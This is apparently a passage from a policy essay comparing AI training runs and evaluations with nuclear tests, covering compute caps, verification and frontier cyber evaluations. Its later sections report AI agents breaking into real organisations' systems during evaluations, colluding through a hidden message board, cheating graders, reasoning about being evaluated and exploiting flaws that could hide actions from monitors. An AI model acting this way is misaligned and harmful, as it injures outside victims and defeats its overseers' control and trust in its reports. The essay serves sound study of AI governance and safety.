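The mixture matters more for what it implies about the effects of a cap. If the 1974 treaty is the model, a cap might do little, because warhead development continued under the 150-kiloton ceiling. The drafters believe that the treaty hindered larger warheads "at least somewhat", and a stronger claim would be hard to support. If the naval treaty is the model, a cap would directly determine what developers may build. Like the naval treaty, the draft sets a maximum size for each new item, but like a test ban, it lets everyone keep what they have. A company could keep using a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP but could not train another that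 large. The drafters do not make this comparison, but it follows from their rules.

### The case for the run as the test

A large training run teaches its developers some things they could not predict, as the Trinity test did when its yield surprised most of the bomb's builders. AI developers can estimate fairly well how much a model's average prediction error will fall as they add computation, but they have to train the model to find out which abilities it will gain. They learn this mostly by evaluating the run's checkpoints, though, so a run that nobody evaluated would teach them rather little.

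The drafters add that a ceiling on computation reduces the risk of crossing a dangerous threshold by accident, a benefit they say the 1974 treaty does not share. A training run can also affect systems outside the data centre if its tasks let the model act on them, much as fallout can leave a test site.

The size of a run is measurable, as the yield of an explosion is. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, a type that Nvidia makes for AI, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. The arithmetic is easy to check. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so sixteen can perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶:

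10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

That assumes the chips work at full speed all week, which real chips do not. The drafters also get 7.3 days, but they assume that the chips run at half their top speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers at half speed, the run would take about two weeks. A developer might try to make a run look smaller by using shorter numbers, so the draft counts either the operations as performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

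Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a large training run as "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, electricity and coordination, and it can produce evidence before the model is complete. Preparations for nuclear tests were also visible. In 1977 a Soviet satellite saw South Africa's drilling, which gave other governments time to object. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special monitoring hardware in the data centres and build a separate centre that both sides had checked and trusted, where they could analyse sensitive data without revealing it to each other.

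There is much less to detect once training is over. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, had the same first stage as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) uses this example to argue that AI has no comparable signal, because a model's weights and code give no outward sign of how it will behave. The training run may be governments' best opportunity to gather evidence from outside the laboratory.

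#### How much warning a run gives

The argument from visibility is strongest for the largest runs, but Article IV's ceiling is far below those. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes between 280,000 and 700,000 chip-hours, depending on how efficiently the chips work. At two dollars per chip-hour, the rate assumed earlier, it costs between $0.6 million and $1.4 million, which many companies could afford.

It is also quick. The table gives the time that H100 chips would need at the drafters' assumed speed, and the drafters' rough view of how hard a cluster of each size is to find. The times extend the drafters' calculation to larger clusters. Actual runs would take longer, because chips spend more time waiting for each other as their number grows.

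| Chips | Difficulty of finding the cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Easy | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The clusters that satellites and electricity records would reveal can finish a forbidden run in about a day or less, and their owners could then go back to serving customers. Small clusters are slow enough to give a long warning, but inspectors may never find them. The draft therefore relies on monitors inside the data centres who check what the chips are doing. Daley makes the general point that a system which discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He recommends continuous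 checks during training and a quick procedure for demanding an inspection.

The 73 days in the first row reflect a weakness in the draft treaty. Groups of up to 16 chips could stay outside monitored facilities, because few individuals own that many and a set cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues reason that such a group would need two years to break the main ceiling. But it could exceed the ceiling on post-training in two and a half months, or perhaps five at more ordinary efficiency, by starting from an old model whose weights anyone can download.

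#### What monitors would learn besides the size

A seismic station can record a foreign explosion without anyone's permission. A monitor checking whether a training run stayed below a ceiling may need to know how many chips the data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what program they are running. Daley warns that this information would also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do national-security work.

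His central argument is that such problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying will restrict what monitors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and raise the fear of spying again. Better analysis software does not solve this, because it helps to extract secrets from the monitoring data as well as to find cheating. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected side confirm what the monitors collected and kept. He thinks no one has yet shown that this can be done against a determined state.

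Daley's own example of an agreement is looser than the MIRI draft. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and accept monitoring of it, but both could go on training larger models. This would make a surprise less likely without slowing either country down. It would suit two states that each expect the other to keep up, but a state that thinks a small lead could become a permanent monopoly has no reason to give warning. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and shared vulnerability, and that a race for such a monopoly might offer no similar basis for restraint.

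Existing arrangements between Washington and Beijing don't go even that far. After their September 2026 summit, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and the American account also mentions a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out that these measures would not restrain development and include no means of verification or enforcement.

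### The run as manufacture

The main objection to calling a training run a test is that the run makes the thing it is supposed to test. A nuclear test destroys the bomb and leaves its builders with data, while a training run leaves a model that its developer can use and copy as often as it likes. A state that accepts a nuclear test ban can still possess a bomb it has never exploded, as South Africa did. A developer that accepts a training cap cannot possess an untrained model in the same sense, because what it has is chips, data and code, which are more like a supply of uranium and a set of drawings.

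The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests restricted which weapons states could test at full yield, but not which ones they could deploy. The United States could still deploy the B83 bomb by relying on reduced-yield tests and calculation. A cap on training would also restrict what AI developers can deploy. A developer can train a small model and use the results to predict some properties of a larger one, but it can't deploy the larger one without first doing the training run that the cap prohibits.

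Scher and colleagues' argument for the cap fits manufacture better than testing. They argue that the world must stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once one exists, merely using it might cause a catastrophe, so governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require much more invasive measures. If a training run, like a nuclear test, only proved a capability the developer already had, stopping it would come too late.

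Other parts of the draft go beyond anything in the test-ban treaties. Article I commits the parties not to engage in activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. Article II treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build it. The preamble of the 1996 treaty mentions limits on development only as a hoped-for effect, but the MIRI draft makes them an obligation. It also restricts research on better training methods, whereas the test bans let warhead design continue, which India objected to. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that capabilities would keep rising through better algorithms if the agreement limited only computation.

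The draft's enforcement methods also resemble controls on nuclear material more than test-ban verification. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, distinguishes two tasks that AI writers often conflate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody within a state diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons, while arms-control verification checks whether states are keeping an agreement with one another, such as a promise not to test. The training cap is an agreement between states, but the draft would enforce it mainly with the IAEA's tools. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, move it into a declared facility and register it. Inspectors would then monitor the chips. The drafters cite the IAEA's monitoring of more than 700 nuclear facilities as a precedent. Nobody has enforced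 a test ban by accounting for plutonium, which test bans do not restrict. The comparison with the draft is an inference that Panda and McKeon do not make.

On this reading the cap is more like a ban on making fissile material for weapons, a condition that the United States and Britain dropped from the test-ban talks in 1959. But a ban on producing plutonium would limit how many bombs a state can make, while a training cap forbids making the first model of a larger kind and doesn't limit copies of permitted models. Making the first warhead of a larger kind takes a design, a stock of material, an assembled device and usually a test. A training run does the work of nearly all of these at once, so comparing it with any one of them seems partly right.

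Computation, measured in FLOP, is also an input to a model, whereas yield is the output of a bomb. A ceiling on yield directly limits the explosive power of tests. The nearest nuclear equivalent to computation would be the kilograms of uranium in a device or the work spent enriching it. Just as weapon designers can get a larger explosion from the same uranium by improving the design, AI developers can get a more capable model from the same computation.

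A kiloton is the same size as it was in 1974, but the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling fast. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would produce what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. To keep control of the same capabilities, the agreement would also have to lower its threshold for monitored clusters, from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then be monitoring home computers, which the drafters call undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. These figures are now two years old, and the trend may have changed.

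### What counts as one run

A limit on each run is only as good as the definition of a run. Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)" in a heading of their essay. The 1996 treaty never defined a nuclear explosion, which is partly why governments still argue about very small ones. The 1990 protocol to the 1974 treaty did define a single test. It counts several explosions as one test if they happen within a tenth of a second and within a circle two kilometres across, and it adds up their yields.

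The draft agreement defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. The definition names pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and several other methods, so a developer could not escape the cap by calling its work something else. But neither Article II nor Article IV has a rule, like the limits of two kilometres and a tenth of a second for nuclear explosions, for deciding when two pieces of training on the same model are separate runs.

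This matters most for post-training, because a developer can do it repeatedly. Read literally, Article IV would let a developer put one model through ten post-training runs of just under 10²³ FLOP each, for a total close to the ceiling for an entirely new model. Inspectors would have to approve each run, and they could refuse the fourth or fifth. But runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, and a hundred of those could add up to the same total. The agency could presumably treat such a series as one process, but it would have to defend that interpretation against a government with a reason to disagree.

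The line between pre-training and post-training is also unclear. The notes describe the lower ceiling as a rule for models older than the agreement, but Article IV applies it to every post-training run. Under the article, a new model could receive 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training but only a tenth as much in any later run, which would rule out the recent practice of using nearly as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A developer would then want to classify its reinforcement learning as pre-training. The definitions leave some room for this, since they count it as pre-training if it takes place before the model adapts to any particular task.

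Developers can also split a training run across several sites. Daley treats this as a separate problem from detecting a secret data centre, because monitors may see every part of a run shared among several companies or countries and still have to decide whether the parts belong together and who is responsible. He lists how to add up such runs among the questions the parties would fight over. At the drafters' assumed speed, 63 groups of 16 chips would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP if they could cooperate perfectly. In practice, slow internet connections would prevent this, because training requires the chips to exchange large amounts of data.

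The draft uses this obstacle in its definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or have been networked by their owner to work together. A limit on memory makes it even harder to divide a large model among small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues also forbid owners to network small groups of chips or move them between sites to avoid monitoring. The draft is therefore fairly precise about which chips to count together, but it doesn't specify which computations to count together.

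Reinforcement learning also raises the question of which computation to count. Much of it goes into having the model attempt tasks, rather than into adjusting the weights afterwards, and these attempts look just like ordinary use of the model. If the agency counted only the adjustments, a developer could report a much smaller run than it had carried out. The draft's definition covers the whole "process" that optimises the parameters, which probably includes the attempts, but a developer could argue that it had produced them earlier for another purpose and reused them as data.

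The cap does not cover the computation used to run a finished model. A model can often solve a harder problem if it generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Daley points out that this can add new capabilities without a new training run, and concludes that training computation cannot permanently serve as a measure of what models can do. Scher and colleagues see the same trend as an early sign that their approach may weaken. They capped only training because they wanted people to be able to keep using the existing models they consider safe, and because monitoring use would be more intrusive. Nuclear weapons do not have this problem, because computation done after a warhead is built does not increase its yield.

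## The evaluation as the test: measuring Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, an American AI company, announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reported that only a select group of technology and cybersecurity companies would get to try the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, also had early access and had the model attack a simulated company network.

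A trial like this one looks more like the proof test of a weapon than any other event in an AI model's life cycle does. The model already existed, its makers expected a lot of it, and the trial showed how well it worked under controlled conditions.

### The 32-step attack

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of exercise. In one, called capture-the-flag, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each of these exercises tests skills in isolation, while a real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines.

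AISI had built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, to get closer to a real attack. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. The evaluators gave Mythos Preview network access, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. It was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

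The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it, it lacked common security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial systems.

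In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and solved Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without a new release.

With only ten attempts, though, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent (the 95 percent interval). If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. AISI does not give these figures, which follow from its counts. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the newer checkpoint really was better.

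### What people learned from the result

Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do by evaluating it, because the training run alone did not show this. In a passage quoted by Claw Times, Anthropic wrote that it "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In one of the company's trials, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks on Firefox's JavaScript engine in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

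So Anthropic already knew that the model was unusually good at hacking, and AISI's trial gave other people a reason to believe it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that governments thought they needed independent verification, and that AISI could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models because it had been running the same cyber tests since 2023. Fetter's distinction between a warhead's reliability and other people's confidence in it applies well here, because the trial raised confidence in Anthropic's claims without changing the model.

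The British government used such results to advise companies. In December AISI reported that two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The National Cyber Security Centre then told British organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

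Rival developers also learned from the Mythos Preview results that a model could carry out a long attack without help. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that attacks the company's own models, estimated that competitors would need six to eighteen months to ship something comparable. In AISI's May results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had in April, so his estimate looks too long, at least on this exercise. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated.

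The first tests of the later nuclear powers similarly informed the world, but foreign governments could detect those explosions themselves. Rivals learned how Mythos Preview had performed because Anthropic and AISI chose to publish the results.

### Knowledge without new capability

The comparison fails because a model does not need an evaluation to work. An untested implosion bomb might not work, and its designers might need measurements from an explosion to find out why. An evaluation does not change a model's weights, so the April checkpoint could already take over a weakly defended network before AISI tested it. The first person to attack a network with an unevaluated model will get the same result as AISI would.

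A ban on evaluations would therefore limit what people know about models without making any model weaker. It would also leave the developer and the government less prepared than a thief who copied the weights and tried them out. This argument extends the nuclear comparison to a ban that the treaty proposals avoid, since they require evaluations.

Enforcing such a ban would be close to impossible, because evaluations are cheap and easy to hide. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the cost of a median run on Zero Energy as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts would cost about $2,000, compared with about $140 million for the 10²⁶ FLOP training run used earlier as an illustration. Most of the effort went into the simulated network, which took five months to design, build and secure, according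 to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But a developer could do that work in private too.

One institution, AISI, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026 after AI agents in one of them went outside their task and took action against real people, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its work around the start of October. The pause delayed what the British government could learn about the most dangerous cyber skills, and it did not oblige any company to stop training.

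Developers would also learn a good deal about their models by working with them, even if they were forbidden to run formal evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only when Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring.

### Scores that feed back into training

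The best reply is that measurements shape the next design, as data from old tests shaped American warheads. AI developers compare checkpoints, keep the training methods that raise scores and drop those that don't. Without scores they could still train a larger model, but they would have trouble telling which of two training methods was better.

In reinforcement learning the connection is even closer, because the scores drive the training. The same simulated network, with the same tasks and scoring, could serve as an evaluation or as training material, depending only on whether anybody used the scores to adjust the model. A ban on scoring models would then amount to a ban on reinforcement learning, which is a large part of how developers now improve them. AISI and Anthropic do not make this argument, but it follows from how the training works.

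Developers try to keep evaluation separate from training. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes Anthropic's efforts to keep benchmark questions out of the model's training data, since a model that has seen the questions may score well without having the skill. A benchmark kept out of training can influence development only through the engineers who read its scores.

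According to Anthropic, the hacking skills of Mythos Preview were a by-product of general improvements. If so, hacking evaluations cannot have steered its training, though evaluations of coding and reasoning may well have. AISI's reports give no indication that Anthropic used the April results to produce the better checkpoint in May.

The reply works for the evaluations that developers routinely run on their own models, because those are part of development and banning them would hinder the next model. It is much weaker for a single trial by a government institute. Banning either kind of evaluation would leave the abilities of existing models unchanged.

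### How much a score can be trusted

Yield has an agreed physical meaning, and different methods of measuring it tend to give similar results. Even Fermi's estimate at Trinity, which he made by dropping slips of paper, was within about a factor of two, and geological data can correct the larger errors in seismic estimates.

The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much worse the problem can be for AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates models, tried to find its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.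 METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

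These estimates differ because they count success differently, so more careful measurement would not reconcile them. Each choice is defensible, since a model that hacks its own test has shown a real skill, though not the one the test was meant to measure. To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable, METR relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

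OpenAI also had some control over what the public would learn. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

Models can also recognise that they are being evaluated, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A bomb, by contrast, explodes the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

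AISI has trouble measuring performance at the upper end of its scale. Only six of the narrow cyber tasks it uses to calculate time horizons would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each narrow task to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of its budget for simulated networks, because without the limit models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon. Scores on The Last Ones also kept rising with the number of tokens, and the programmer Willison (2026) passes on Drew Breunig's observation that AISI got better results the more it spent. A model's published score therefore depends partly on the budget the evaluator chose.

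AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them. But the results might also overstate how well the models would do against the network AISI meant to build, because the one it tested was easier. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step AISI had intended to require. The evaluators had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation.

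### Rules in which a score stops training

Test-ban treaties forbid nuclear tests, whereas the AI proposals that give evaluations a legal role require evaluations and stop a model's training or release when the results are bad. Evaluations under these proposals are like the seismometers that monitor a test ban, because both show whether someone has exceeded a limit. None of the proposals describes evaluations this way, but the comparison fits their rules better than comparing evaluations to the explosion.

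Baker's 2023 example of a halt triggered by a cyber benchmark is harder to apply than it looks, because someone has to choose the limit. Suppose the benchmark had been The Last Ones and the limit had been success in half of all attempts. The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview, with three successes in ten, would have passed, and the May checkpoint, with six, would have stopped the training. Yet each result is compatible with a true success rate above or below half. About forty attempts per checkpoint would usually be enough to tell a true rate of 30 percent from one of 60. More attempts would not have helped METR, which had trouble deciding which attempts were successes. The parties would also have to agree on the token budget, because a low one could keep a dangerous model under the limit.

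Also in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme without a treaty in which leading developers would evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate pauses in response to the results. At the time, results that would trigger a pause were still largely hypothetical, at least for hacking. According to AISI, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

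*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews that scheme and others, then proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". A FLOP threshold would determine which models the treaty covers, but developers could exceed it. Public institutes such as AISI would evaluate each covered model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control unacceptable, the states would have to make sure that development paused. The MIRI draft, by contrast, forbids any run above its ceiling regardless of evaluation results, unless the agency grants an exemption.

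The treaty and Baker's example differ most in who has to prove what. Under Baker's rule, training continues until a score shows the model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so a reading as unclear as METR's would count against the developer. Their review includes experts on both sides. Luca Righetti assumes policymakers will need proof of danger, and wants trials that nobody could dismiss, such as a randomised experiment on whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers provide evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries must, but concede that nobody can yet provide the ideal kind, which would require understanding how a model reaches its conclusions.

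Righetti also argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The second claim seems right, since answering questions about biology is a long way from building a weapon. The first is harder to accept after AISI's results, because a low score may only mean that the evaluators used too few tokens. AISI has said that evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe.

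*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that two rival states would also each need to know that the other had submitted the right model, that the process would not leak secrets in either direction, and that the evaluation measured what it was supposed to. Secure hardware may help with the first two, because it could run only code that both sides had approved and check that the model under evaluation was the one the developer was training or using. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about the third, because the science of evaluation is still at an early stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates checking that a model scores below an agreed threshold from knowing whether that threshold keeps people safe.

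A rule that halts development when a score reaches a limit also acts late, because the checkpoint that earned the score already exists and its developer can copy it. If the April result had triggered a halt, Anthropic would still have had a model that could take over a small network. The halt would have stopped it from training the better model that AISI evaluated in May, unless it had already done so. An evaluation-triggered halt therefore limits further improvement but leaves the developer with the models it has, as the test bans left states with the warheads they had already proven.

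## Evaluations and training runs that reached outside systems

Fallout from open-air nuclear tests affected people who had no part in the tests. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported something comparable. Models they were evaluating broke into other organisations' computers, and in September a model that OpenAI was still training got onto the internet without permission.

### The attack on Hugging Face

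Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent, a model that carries out a long series of actions on its own, had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

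OpenAI had been evaluating the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release. Some agents running on Sol also took part. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and cooperated through an improvised message board.

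The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Some agents copied private evaluation data to a public page. Agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on another company's cloud service, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

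Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a combined six days at OpenAI examining the attack. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board quickly joined. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

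The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the software scoring their work operated. Many had been given impossible tasks and soon found ways to produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found those answers. According to OpenAI, the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, so the account of those comes only from OpenAI, which dates the first message between agents to a training run on 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who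 handled a related outage in July did not understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

OpenAI also had software that monitored the models' reasoning during many training runs, but had not used it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

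### Three breaches at Anthropic, then a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercises.

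Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

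Anthropic's July account treated the breaches as closer to operational mistakes than to failures of alignment, the training that is supposed to make a model act as its developers intend. Anthropic has since revised that judgment and now describes two faults in the models themselves: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they took harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its recorded run and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. Its behavior did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The internal model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now, because that model kept attacking in most of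 the reruns.

The longer investigation found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then had software search about 481 million records, including those of training environments, and found nothing else as severe.

A seismic network can detect a nuclear explosion that the testing state wants to hide, but the first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest of the three July cases had gone undetected for about three months, and the January case for about seven. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions.

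### The training run in September

In both July cases the harm occurred during evaluations. On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's own account. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the agent sent a query to a public chatbot. (The model that OpenAI shelved that month, GPT-6.1 Astra, was a separate case.)

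OpenAI said it had contained the incident, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing the technology news site TechCrunch, reports that the agent's access to the chatbot led to a leak. This is the clearest case of a training run, rather than an evaluation, reaching an outside service. It shows that a model can act on the world and leak information before its training is complete. But OpenAI described the internet access as limited, and the case is weaker evidence of serious harm than the July break-ins.

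There may be worse cases that OpenAI has not described in detail. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### The pauses and what ended them

OpenAI first paused training in August because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and the largest run was still on hold on 26 August. The company also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 percent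 to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

The September incident led to a broader 11-day halt in training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and in much of their internal use. Training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then repaired the flaws. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

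Anthropic briefly stopped its own hacking evaluations and paused those by outside partners for longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a pause of several weeks in the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. By 31 August most of that training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for review. According to InfoCom, Anthropic separately delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks but said the delay was unrelated to safety incidents.

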